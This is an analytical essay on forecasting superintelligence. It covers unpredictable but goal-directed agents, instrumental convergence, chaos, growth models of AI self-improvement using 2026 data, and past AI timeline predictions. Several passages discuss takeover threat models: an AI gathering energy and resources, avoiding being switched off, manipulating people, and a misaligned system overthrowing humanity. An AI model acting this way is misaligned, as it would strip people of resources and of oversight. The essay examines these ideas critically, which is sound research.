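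To predict a winner from the principle that the more capable player will win, we have to know which player is more capable. Before AlphaGo played Lee, nobody could be sure, and finding out was part of the reason for the match. Someone who knew that AlphaGo was stronger should have taken its strange move as a sign that it had found something good, while someone who thought Lee was stronger could reasonably have taken the move for a mistake.

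Move 37 was unexpected, but people could have considered it. A Go board has 361 points, and 36 moves had come before, so anyone could have listed the roughly 325 points still open. Manheim, in *Davidmanheim's Shortform*, asks whether the move is impossible to understand in the terms Go experts use, or whether it belongs to a new style that people can now understand by revising their ideas about the game. He finds chess a clearer case, because people can follow the games of AlphaZero, a superhuman program, which is still playing chess even when its moves look alien.

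Arbital uses the term "strong cognitive uncontainability" for a harder case than move 37, in which an agent uses facts we don't know in strategies we wouldn't recognise as successful even if we saw them in advance. Someone in the 11th century who wanted to cool a house could have understood a plan to run river water over its surfaces, but could have studied a drawing of an air conditioner without seeing why it would work. A forecaster from that century would have left the air conditioner off a list of possible cooling methods entirely, rather than assigning it a low probability. A superintelligence acting in the world would probably have many options of this kind.

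### Knowing the destination

People may still be able to predict the result of an agent's actions when strong cognitive uncontainability makes its methods hard to predict. In *Belief in Intelligence*, on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky imagines visiting a distant city where a friend drives him to the airport. He can't predict whether the friend will turn left or right at any junction, but before he gets into the car he is confident that they will arrive, even without knowing where in the city they start.

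He does need to know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan well enough to get there, and knows the city. Likewise, he can forecast that Kasparov will beat an ordinary grandmaster because he knows what Kasparov is trying to do. *Expected Creative Surprises*, another of his essays, describes "a weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes".

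A predictable result of unpredictable steps is no proof of intelligence. When the forum LessWrong reran *Belief in Intelligence*, a reader objected that people can predict that about half of many fair coin tosses will be heads, even though they can't predict any single toss. But the forecast about the coins follows from the probability of heads on each toss, while the forecast that Deep Blue will win depends on knowing its goal and how good it is at achieving it. That forecast doesn't follow from the 5 percent probability on each move, since RandomBlue has the same probabilities and loses.

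When people try to predict what a superintelligence will do, its goal is the information they are most likely to lack. Yampolskiy notes that in most real cases people may not know a system's overall goal precisely, or may know it only in terms as abstract as making the world better. Improving the system's abilities makes people surer that it will reach its goal but doesn't help them work out what the goal is, just as a passenger can't work out where a driver wants to go from how well the driver drives.

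Knowing an agent's goal lets people predict only part of the result. Yampolskiy writes that there are infinitely many paths to any desirable state of the world, and that the great majority of them are undesirable and unsafe, most with harmful side effects. A driver who cares only about catching the flight will get the passenger there, but might run over a cyclist on the way. Side effects hardly matter in chess, because the game ends and the pieces are put away, but they could be most of what there is to forecast about the world after superintelligence.

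### Means that many goals share

Forecasters who don't know an agent's goal may still be able to predict some of its behaviour. Instrumental convergence is the idea that many different goals call for the same means. An agent that wants to prove theorems and an agent that wants to build statues can both use more energy, materials and computing power, and neither will achieve much if somebody switches it off.

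Yampolskiy quotes an illustration from Arbital in which people find a giant alien machine. They might guess that its makers chose metal pipes because metal would keep its shape, and superconducting cables because they would move electrical power efficiently. They could conclude that the machine had intelligent designers and a purpose, without knowing what the purpose was.

Yampolskiy goes much further. He writes that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on the same instrumental goals, and that these reduce to a single drive to become the most intelligent agent possible. This claim is too strong, because an agent whose only goal is to win its current game of tic-tac-toe gains nothing from more intelligence once it can play perfectly, and an agent that wants to finish one small task and then stop has little use for a large supply of electricity. The prediction is more plausible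 for agents that plan far ahead and have large, open-ended goals.

It is hard to turn "many goals" into a probability because there is no agreed way to count possible goals, just as there is no agreed list of possible worlds after superintelligence. Even if most conceivable goals did reward gathering resources without limit, developers don't pick a system's goals at random. They try to produce particular goals, and the forecast depends on how well they succeed.

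Where instrumental convergence applies, it helps predict the systems' choices more than the final state of the world. Someone who correctly predicts that a superintelligence will collect energy still doesn't know what it will do with that energy. This may not matter for some decisions. People have reason to prevent a superintelligence from taking the land and sunlight they need to live, whatever it would do with those resources.

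### Easy and hard calls

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make this kind of partial prediction central to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a passage from the introduction, quoted in *Book Review*, an online review, they write that it is very difficult to predict when things will happen, who will do them, or in what order. They write that other aspects of the future are predictable with the right knowledge and effort, and that "competent futurism is built around knowing the difference". For example, they think it is relatively easy to notice that something looks possible under the laws of physics and to draw conclusions about the future from that.

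In *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, Quirk considers the passage with the lottery ticket example one of the strongest in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Anyone can predict that a particular ticket will almost certainly not win the jackpot, even though nobody can predict the winning numbers. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), the book's one easy prediction about AI is that by default people will lose control of any superhuman AI they build.

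The lottery example shows that some outcomes are easy to forecast, but not that the outcome of building a more capable AI is one of them. We can confidently forecast that a ticket will lose because we know that the possible draws are countable and equally likely, and that the buyer can't influence them. None of this holds for an AI's goals. The comparison is still a good one if hardly any of the goals a system might acquire are compatible with human survival and developers can do little to steer it towards those. If developers can steer it fairly well, the comparison is weaker, because they have an influence over the outcome that a ticket buyer lacks.

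A review in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, argues that the book's central thesis remains unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard it is to align an AI (make it pursue what people intend), whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The reviewer doubts that the authors can settle these questions conclusively.

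Vingean uncertainty helps mainly with predicting whether a misaligned AI would succeed. If a system is far more capable than people at everything that matters in a conflict, they should expect it to win even though they can't say how. This doesn't help with predicting how hard alignment is, because that depends on which goals a system will have, and the forecast of its success takes the goals as given. What happens before the first superhuman system depends on people's choices and the speed of the transition. The endpoint is therefore easy to predict only for someone who already has some confidence about how hard alignment is. Yudkowsky and Soares have arguments for their answer to that question, but the chess examples are not evidence for it.

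### Chaos and steering

Everything so far has assumed that a sufficiently capable agent gets what it wants. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), written for the research group AI Impacts, questions whether it always could. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially and swamp the forecast after a limited time. Weather simulations are useful for a few days, but after about ten days their forecasts are worse than a guess from historical climate data. More intelligence doesn't remove this limit, because quantum mechanics prevents measurement error from ever reaching zero.

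In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) considers a ball bouncing without friction between three round discs, each with a radius R of 2 centimetres and at least a distance L of 5 centimetres from the others. If the ball's path is off by a tiny distance d, the angle at which it strikes the disc's curved edge is off by at least d/R. The ball leaves at the same angle at which it arrived, so the error in its direction is twice that, 2d/R. By the time it reaches the next disc, it is off course by at least L × 2d/R, which is 5d.

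The error therefore grows at least fivefold with every bounce, so after N bounces it is at least 5ᴺ times the original. An initial error the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows to at least 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disc, so nobody can predict whether the ball will hit the next disc. Better instruments help little, because making the first measurement a million times more precise lets someone predict fewer than nine extra bounces.

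The calculation is sound, but Heninger also concludes from it that an agent that can't predict what will happen can't plan a strategy that works consistently. He adds that professional pinball players do well by avoiding the chaotic parts of the table. They catch the ball on a flipper, aim it up a ramp that scores points and returns the ball, and repeat.

In the LessWrong discussion of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, several commenters cited professional players as evidence against Heninger's argument. One quoted the writer Gwern's claim that professionals can go for days without losing a ball, and that fatigue is their main limit. Another argued that speed, accurate prediction and powerful interventions can substitute for one another. For example, the hot plasma in a fusion reactor is extremely chaotic, but control systems that aren't very smart can hold it in place because they are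 fast enough to correct each deviation before it grows.

The pinball example shows why this works. Suppose a player could measure the ball's position after every bounce and nudge it back to within a tenth of a millimetre of the intended path. Each bounce would enlarge the error to about half a millimetre before the next correction, so the error would stay near that size even over 1,000 bounces. Without corrections, the same player would lose track of the ball after about four bounces.

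*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* also argues that if chaos made effective planning impossible, humans couldn't plan effectively either, and they evidently can. To show that a superintelligence couldn't plan much better than humans, one would have to show that people have already found nearly all the predictable structure in the world, and according to the post there is no good reason to believe that.

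Heninger and Johnson claim less than some of these replies suggest. They say that many tasks can undoubtedly be done much better than humans can do them, and that the long-run statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its path isn't. Most relevantly, they suggest that chaos in the brain may make some human behaviour inherently unpredictable, which would make it harder for a superintelligence to manipulate people. But a manipulator can also watch how someone reacts and adjust what it does next. This would be harder if it couldn't observe the results in time, or if other agents were counteracting its adjustments.

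A more capable agent can also lose for reasons that have nothing to do with prediction. One commenter in the pinball discussion pointed out that in Go even an infinitely intelligent player would lose to an average one who started with enough extra stones. Another replied that people are trying to give AI systems as many stones as they can. A forecast that the more capable side will win therefore has to account for what each side starts with as well as how intelligent it is.

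Feedback can make the future easier to predict for outsiders too. A thermostat set to 20 degrees makes a room's temperature predictable weeks ahead, although nobody can say when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather. A superintelligence might similarly make some features of the world predictable to anyone who knew its goals. Features outside its goals that it didn't disturb would stay as chaotic as they are now.

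## Models of self-improvement and how far their forecasts diverge

The feedback in an intelligence explosion would amplify each gain in capability, but this alone doesn't determine how fast capability would grow. It could grow more and more slowly, by a steady percentage each year, or so abruptly that most of the change came within months. Growth models show which assumptions lead to each of these outcomes.

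### The growth equation

The simplest model fits on one line:

dI/dt = c·I^r

Here, I is the capability of AI systems, t is time in years, and dI/dt is the rate at which capability rises. The constant c sets the initial pace. The exponent r, called the returns parameter, measures how strongly current capability speeds further improvement. Doubling capability multiplies the rate of improvement by 2^r.

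If r is 1, the rate doubles when capability doubles, so capability grows by the same percentage each year. If r is below 1, the rate less than doubles and the percentage growth falls, although capability still rises without limit. If r is above 1, the rate more than doubles and the percentage growth keeps increasing.

In this last case, capability becomes infinite at a definite time. Dividing both sides by I^r and integrating from a starting level I0 gives

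I^(1−r) = I0^(1−r) − c(r − 1)t

When r is above 1, the exponent 1 − r is negative, so the left side approaches zero as capability grows. The right side falls steadily and reaches zero when

t = I0^(1−r) / (c(r − 1))

By then capability has passed every finite level.

Suppose that I0 is 1 and c is 0.7 a year, so that with r = 1 capability roughly doubles every year. Three values of r give these results:

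| Time | r = 0.8 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.93 | 2.01 | 2.13 |
| 2 years | 3.4 | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| 5 years | 14 | 33 | 410 |
| 7 years | 30 | 130 | 310 million |
| 10 years | 80 | 1,100 | diverged at about 7.1 years |

After one year, the fastest case is only about 10 percent ahead of the slowest. A forecaster who also had to estimate c would find the cases even harder to tell apart. With r = 0.8 and c = 0.81, capability reaches 2.13 after one year, the same as in the r = 1.2 case, and the two are within about 3 percent of each other at six months. After ten years, capability is about 125 in the first case, while in the second it has already diverged to infinity.

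Nobody can measure AI progress to within 3 percent. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing. If algorithmic efficiency triples, developers need a third as much computing to reach the same capability. The estimates range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold a year.

Progress can also speed up because inputs from outside the loop are growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff numbers at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, and that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. In the equation, these additions raise c over time, which can make progress accelerate for a while even if r is below 1. They therefore use the term "self-sustaining acceleration" only when progress would keep speeding up without any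 growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute.

The returns parameter, r, affects the speed of the transition more than its date. In the example, capability reaches 1,000 times its starting level after about 5 years with r = 1.2, 10 years with r = 1 and 21 years with r = 0.8, so the slowest case takes about four times as long as the fastest. The next tenfold gain takes 8 months, 3.3 years and nearly 17 years respectively, a 25-fold difference. If superintelligence lay somewhere around these levels, a forecaster unsure about r could still give a rough range of dates but could say very little about how much time people would have to react.

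### Why nothing becomes infinite

Capability goes to infinity in the model only because c and r stay constant forever. Real AI systems have limited chips and electricity, and some kinds of improvement have an obvious ceiling. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that runs at 50 percent efficiency, which can become at most twice as efficient.

A ceiling on capability has little effect on when rapid growth happens, but it determines how far that growth goes. With r = 1.2, capability would reach a ceiling of 10,000 times its starting level after 6.0 years and a ceiling of a million times after 6.7 years. Someone who knew c and r exactly would therefore know when to expect an explosion, but not whether it would end in systems somewhat better than people or vastly better.

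The value of r can also fall over time. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of model training than others, which would produce what they call growth spurts. Suppose that training a model involves two jobs, each of which uses half the computing, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced the computing needed for that job to zero, the total would only halve. Progress would look explosive while that job's computing needs were falling, then stall until AI began to improve the other job. Data from the spurt could fit r = 1.2 very well but be useless for predicting the following year.

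### Whether improvements get harder

The long-running dispute about an intelligence explosion is largely about the value of r. Chalmers's proportionality thesis says that design ability rises in proportion to intelligence. This corresponds to r = 1 if each generation also takes equally long to design. r is above 1 only if later generations arrive faster or bring larger proportional gains.

In his reply to critics, Chalmers called the proportionality thesis the key issue and was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries had concentrated on it. The AI researcher Drew McDermott had objected that a series of ever-smaller gains approaches a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions exclude such a series, because each generation has to surpass the last by at least some fixed amount. This requirement meets the formal objection but gives no reason to expect that real systems will make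 such gains. To support that expectation, Chalmers claimed that small differences in design ability tend to produce much larger differences in the systems designed, and that it would be extremely surprising if evolution had come close to the limits of what is possible.

He also reported a parody from a teacher in one of his audiences. A superteacher is someone who teaches better than any existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone would believe this, since a teacher who is 10 percent better may not produce pupils who are 10 percent better at teaching, and human brains limit what any teacher can achieve. Chalmers thought a defender of the original argument could say that AI design differs in these respects. The parody still shows that the argument's form does not guarantee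 an explosion, because whether one follows depends on facts about the activity.

Hanson objected in 1998 that people usually make the easiest improvements first, so the task gets harder as the improver gets better. Schools teach the most valuable concepts first, and the gains from further schooling eventually fall off. Average IQ scores rose greatly over the twentieth century, but at a steady rate. Computers had for decades made engineers "smarter" without speeding up Moore's law, the regular growth in the number of components on a chip, because the design tasks got harder at the same time.

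Economists have since measured this pattern. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Nicholas Bloom and others, which found that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors took more and more research. In the equation's terms, r was well below 1 when the number of researchers stayed the same.

Hanson and the economists were describing research by humans, and better chips or crops did not directly create more researchers. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, argue that AI research and development (R&D) could be different once AI does most of it. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They accept that earlier technologies also had feedback loops, such as better chips running better chip-design tools, but people still did most of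 the work. As AI takes over a growing share of research tasks, each advance speeds up more of the work that leads to the next one.

Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer's chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ. They write that after full automation, the current pace of efficiency gains would multiply the AI workforce a hundredfold within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. A million researchers wouldn't make progress a thousand times as fast as a thousand, since many would duplicate one another's work or have to wait for someone else's results.

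Whether the workforce could grow faster than research gets harder depends on the return to research effort, which researchers estimate by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Suppose human research effort had to grow 10 percent a year to keep efficiency growing at 12 percent a year, a return of 1.2. After full automation, a 12 percent gain in efficiency would let the same chips run about 12 percent more AI researchers. That exceeds the 10 percent needed to keep progress steady, so progress would speed up. With a return of 0.8, the workforce would grow by only 8 percent and progress would slow.

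Chan and colleagues report central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for the return to research effort in three subfields of AI, based on historical data that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill analysed. If the return stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, and a year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. The return differs from the exponent r and shares only its threshold of 1, so a return of 1.2 does not correspond to the r = 1.2 column in the table.

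These estimates are weak evidence against Hanson's objection for AI software. Chan and colleagues say that the data are limited and that their modelling assumptions are simplified. The estimates also come from a period when people did the research and the supply of computing power grew quickly, but the forecast concerns AI researchers working with a fixed stock of chips.

Finney and colleagues had argued over a similar extrapolation in the 1998 email discussion. Hanson pointed out that progress had sped up enormously over the last hundred thousand years without a change in the speed of human brains, and that computers had become much faster over the last century without much increase in the rate of progress. Finney replied that computers might still make up too little of the world's thinking power to matter, and that this could change within decades. Hanson answered that if computing came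 to dominate the economy and kept growing at its usual rate, the economy might double every two years, but he doubted this was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. His answer assumes that computing would keep growing at the same rate after computers took over the work of improving it, which is the point in dispute.

Vinge described a pessimistic possibility, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", in which the maximum effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's power, so each doubling of hardware power adds the same fixed amount. He offered it as what analysts in 2050 might say if the singularity had never come, and admitted that he had not defined "effectiveness" quantitatively. To tell which future was approaching, he proposed looking at how people build large systems. He would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint if they kept using conventional software engineering,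 and would expect the singularity if they turned to methods closer to biology. Developers now train neural networks instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, so his test favours the singularity.

### Experiments, data and time

Most new ideas in AI need testing, so adding researchers helps only if they have enough computing power to run the tests. A million AI researchers sharing the same chips might spend most of their time waiting for results. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10 percent of OpenAI's R&D computing in 2024 went into final training runs. The rest went into experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model.

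How much this matters depends on how large the experiments have to be, and nobody has the data to settle that. Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data that software alone cannot produce an intelligence explosion if the computing needed for experiments grows in proportion to the largest training runs. Experiments would need to grow this way if methods that work in small models often failed in large ones. But researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and better research might make such extrapolation more reliable.

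Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how easily AI developers can substitute researchers for computing from how the mix of the two changed with their relative prices. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies could give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing and compare the results. A cheaper method would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. Companies could therefore reduce this uncertainty within months, unlike the uncertainty about what a superintelligence would value.

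Training runs also need computing power, and some algorithms are better only when there is a lot of it. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with the formula C = min(A, T) × T, where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If A and T are both 100, capability is 10,000. Raising A to 1,000 leaves capability at 10,000 until someone builds more chips, because T is still the smaller number. They cite Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who found that algorithmic progress was faster at large scales than at small ones. However, this may be partly because developers expected ever more computing power and so looked for algorithms that would use it. AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips might look for different ones.

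A shortage of data could slow progress more in some fields than in others. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress past 2028. In mathematics and programming, models can generate their own attempts and learn from which ones succeed, because a computer can check the result within seconds. This partly applies to AI research too, since an AI agent can change training code and see whether the model improves. In biology, the equivalent check may take weeks in a laboratory.

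A leading training run can last three months or more, so if every generation had to be trained from scratch, there could be no more than about four generations a year, however fast the AI researchers thought. Developers can partly get around this limit by improving an existing model after its main training or by finding ways to train faster, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go. The limit would rule out the transition within "a month or two" that Vinge considered, unless the improvements came mostly from work on existing models. A very large change within a few years would still be possible.

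### What measurements in 2026 show

Cunningham and colleagues expressed the condition for self-sustaining acceleration as a number that a company could check. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines models' results on many benchmarks into one scale. They estimate from past models that each tripling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 points. They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year.

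With these values, the loop sustains itself if one more point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15 percent. Algorithmic efficiency then also rises by about 15 percent, which is enough to add another point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching to the newer model made its research at least 15 percent more productive.

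The actual gain seems to be smaller than 15 percent per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. In a later survey, published with the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. At 15 percent per point, they would have become more than nine times as productive.

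The 9 percent is probably too high as an average for the period. People's reports of their own productivity are unreliable, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. A survey of technical workers by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4 percent per point. But the gain per point could be higher for the newest models than the average since early 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is increasing.

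The 15 percent threshold is no firmer than the 9 percent. It depends on the return to research, for which researchers have very different estimates. Putting some of them into the same formula gives these thresholds, with research effort tripling every year in all rows but the fourth:

| Assumption | Return to research | Gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year (small models) | 0.37 | 42% |
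| Efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year (leading models) | 0.83 | 18% |
| Efficiency grows threefold a year (Cunningham and colleagues) | 1.0 | 15% |
| Highest central estimate in Chan and colleagues | 1.9 | 8% |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year | 2.1 | 7% |

In the last two rows, a gain of 9 percent per point would already be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. The rows aren't equally credible, and some cover only the first stage of training while others cover the whole process. Research effort may also now be growing much faster than threefold, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Faster growth would lower the return and raise the threshold. The published inputs put the threshold anywhere from well above the current estimate to slightly below it. The calculation is therefore more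 useful for identifying what to measure than for determining whether AI companies have passed it.

Chan and colleagues also conclude that productivity gains have not reached the threshold but that newer systems are likely approaching it. They cite an earlier version of the paper by Cunningham and colleagues for this conclusion, so it isn't independent confirmation.

Other figures show how much of the research AI does. Chan and colleagues report Anthropic's own measurements, according to which AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. The share of its R&D work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind the second figure, so outsiders can't easily check it.

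How much AI speeds up research depends on how long the remaining work takes, not only on the share AI does. If AI did its 26 percent instantly and people took as long as before on the other 74 percent, the whole would take 74 percent as long, so research would go about 1.35 times as fast. On the same assumptions, AI would have to do half the work to double the pace and nine tenths to raise it tenfold. The real effect could be larger, because AI also speeds up tasks that people still lead, or smaller, because people have to check what it does. Hard-to-automate tasks matter so much because, by the same arithmetic, automation brings modest gains for most of its course and very large ones only near the end. A modest speed-up today therefore doesn't show that a large one is far away.

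The evidence about those hard tasks is mixed. In a test of AI research decisions reported by Cunningham and colleagues, Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025. But Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days. If the remaining failures are in a few skills that improve slowly, the rise from 26 percent towards full automation could take much longer than the rise from 1 percent to 26 percent did.

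Outsiders can't fill in the rest of the formula. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much companies spend on running AI systems for research, compared with what they spend on staff and experiments. A few companies could look up these figures, but for now outside forecasters have to guess at them when estimating the speed of the transition. Cunningham's and Chan's groups both ask for such figures, and Chan's group wants governments to consider requiring companies to report them.

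### From faster research to a changed world

These models all concern progress in AI, but a rapid rise in capability need not change the rest of the world at the same pace. Max More, another of the 1998 commenters, doubted that even a sudden leap to superintelligence would transform the world overnight. He argued that a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and slower machines, and would have to run experiments and wait for the results. More pointed out that businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity clearly improved, because they first had to reorganise their work. He expected change to speed up a great deal, but over years or decades.

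Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which produce economic value. The self-improvement loop needs only the narrow kind. AI could become superhuman at optimising code, and improve very fast at it, while remaining mediocre at work where success is hard to check. A forecaster could then correctly predict an explosion in AI research but be wrong about nearly all of its expected effects.

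There are some signs of such a gap. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three. Local opposition has also slowed data centre construction, with developers cancelling at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026. These figures fit More's expectations, but they describe systems well short of superintelligence, so we can't infer from them how long firms and governments would resist something far more capable.

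The economy can also speed up the loop. Better AI earns its developers more money, which they spend on chips, data and staff that make the next model better. Cunningham and colleagues think this is already happening inside individual companies. In their model, economic loops could together push progress over the threshold even if the software loop alone were too weak. The economic loops would be slower, because building chip factories and power stations takes years.

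In the 1998 discussion, Finney suggested that laboratories might produce new ideas far faster than society could absorb them, increasing the strain between people who pushed ahead and people who hung back. Hanson replied that people had always had many more ideas than they could put into practice. That is true, but the delays do not affect every technology equally. Chan and colleagues compare viruses with vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus copies itself and spreads unaided, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one person at a time. The frictions More described would therefore slow some defences more than the threats they are meant to stop, so a forecast that change will be gradual on average does not establish whether a threat or its defence will arrive first.

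## Predicted dates and the interval of twenty to thirty years

Forecasters can use a growth model to estimate how fast capability would rise once AI does much of its own research, but not when that will begin. Since the 1950s, scientists and writers have predicted dates for human-level or superhuman AI, mostly based on their own judgement. Several of those dates have passed.

### Early dates

In 1957 Herbert Simon gave a speech he had written with Allen Newell, his collaborator on some of the first AI programs. According to Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), he said that machines that think, learn and create already existed, and that "in a visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. He gave no year, so nobody could show that he had missed it. But he and Newell also predicted that a computer would be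 world chess champion within ten years, as the University at Buffalo's *Philosophy of Computer Science* notes. Deep Blue beat Kasparov forty years after the speech, and it could do little besides play chess, so someone who had dated the chess milestone correctly would still have known very little about when machines would match the whole range of human thought.

Good was more careful in 1965, when he called it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, which left 35 years. Nobody did, but he had claimed only better than even odds. If he meant 60 percent, his Brier score is 0.36, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50 percent. He also had a reason to hope for an early date, since he opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

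Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, expected human-level AI much sooner. The journalist Brad Darrach (1970) asked other researchers about Minsky's timetable, and many thought it might be somewhat wishful. A common reply was "give us 15 years", so Minsky must have expected the machine before 1985. Both dates passed without human-level AI. Because Darrach's article is a journalist's account, the exact terms of Minsky's forecast are less certain than those of Good's.

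### Vinge's thirty years

By 1993 such forecasts had a bad reputation. In his essay, Vinge cites the writer Charles Platt's observation that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like his for thirty years. To make clear when his own thirty years would end, Vinge named calendar years: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." This made his forecast much easier to check, but it didn't answer Platt's complaint that people had made the same prediction before and been wrong.

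Vinge believed that people would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. They hadn't by 2023, when the thirty years ended, and they still haven't, as the debugging failures that Chan and colleagues report for GPT-6 show. The abstract of his essay contains a weaker claim, that within thirty years people would have the "technological means" to create superhuman intelligence, and nobody can settle that one yet. If a superintelligence appears in 2028 and runs on chips and methods already in use in 2023, Vinge's defenders could say the means existed in time. He also counted computer interfaces so intimate that their users could reasonably be considered superhumanly intelligent, which gives his defenders another way to claim success.

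Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 is still open. The event he predicted did not happen before 2005, and four years of the window remain at the end of 2026. Vinge attached no probability to the window. Suppose he had given 5 percent to the years before 2005, spread 90 percent evenly over the 26 years from 2005 to 2030, and left 5 percent for later or never. If the event hasn't happened by the end of 2026, the remaining four years hold about 14 percent of the original probability, compared with 5 percent for later or never. The chance that it won't happen by the end of 2030 is then about 27 percent, up from 5 percent at the start. This calculation accounts only for the passing of time, so anyone impressed by recent progress in AI would put that chance lower.

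Vinge based the date largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He also expected the software to take many false starts, so that self-aware machines would come only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. But nobody knew how powerful the brain was. At a 1992 workshop he describes, most participants accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that equally powerful hardware was ten to forty years away. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of 1,000 of the brain. Another suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believe, in which case computers might fall short by a factor of as much as ten billion.

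If hardware power doubles every year and a half, a factor of 1,000 takes about 15 years and a factor of ten billion about 50. The two minorities would therefore have expected hardware to match the brain in about 2007 and 2042, even if they agreed about the trend. Vinge thought that in the second case the singularity might never come, because people would not be able to automate the design work needed to keep hardware improving.

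Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, still regarded the singularity as the most likely outcome short of catastrophe. He also imagined a future in which it hasn't happened by 2040 and ageing enthusiasts are asking where it is. In that future, large software projects fail more and more spectacularly, nobody can make good use of better hardware, and manufacturers slow down their improvements. The rapid growth in the stock of AI chips since 2007 is evidence against this scenario, but it doesn't make the thirty-year forecast correct.

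The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. In the test, a judge converses in writing with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Alan Turing had estimated that machines would pass 30 percent of the time by 2000. Kurzweil's date is still three years away, and whether a machine has passed may depend on the rules, because fooling a casual judge for five minutes is much easier than fooling an expert for two hours. Kurzweil's date for the singularity, 2045, is too distant to check.

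| Forecaster | Year made | Prediction | Interval | Status at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | Computer is world chess champion | 10 years | Failed; took 40 years |
| Good | 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine, more probable than not, by 2000 | 35 years | Did not happen |
| Minsky's colleagues | 1970 | Human-level AI | 15 years | Failed |
| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years | 30 years | Failed in 2023 |
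| Vinge | 1993 | The same, not before 2005 or after 2030 | 12 to 37 years | Lower limit held, upper limit open |
| Kurzweil | 2002, in a bet | Computer passes the Turing test by 2029 | 27 years | Open |

### Ninety-five predictions

People remember the most striking forecasts, so a handful of famous ones can't show what forecasters usually say. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, examined a larger collection. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had compiled it for the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI) by searching the literature, where they found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 included a date for AI with abilities comparable to a human's.

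Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. He used the midpoint if the predictor gave a range, the year with a 50 percent probability if the predictor gave one, and the median answer for a group of experts. Some people had predicted partial AI or superintelligence instead of human-level AI. He didn't correct their dates, because the two kinds of prediction were about equally common.

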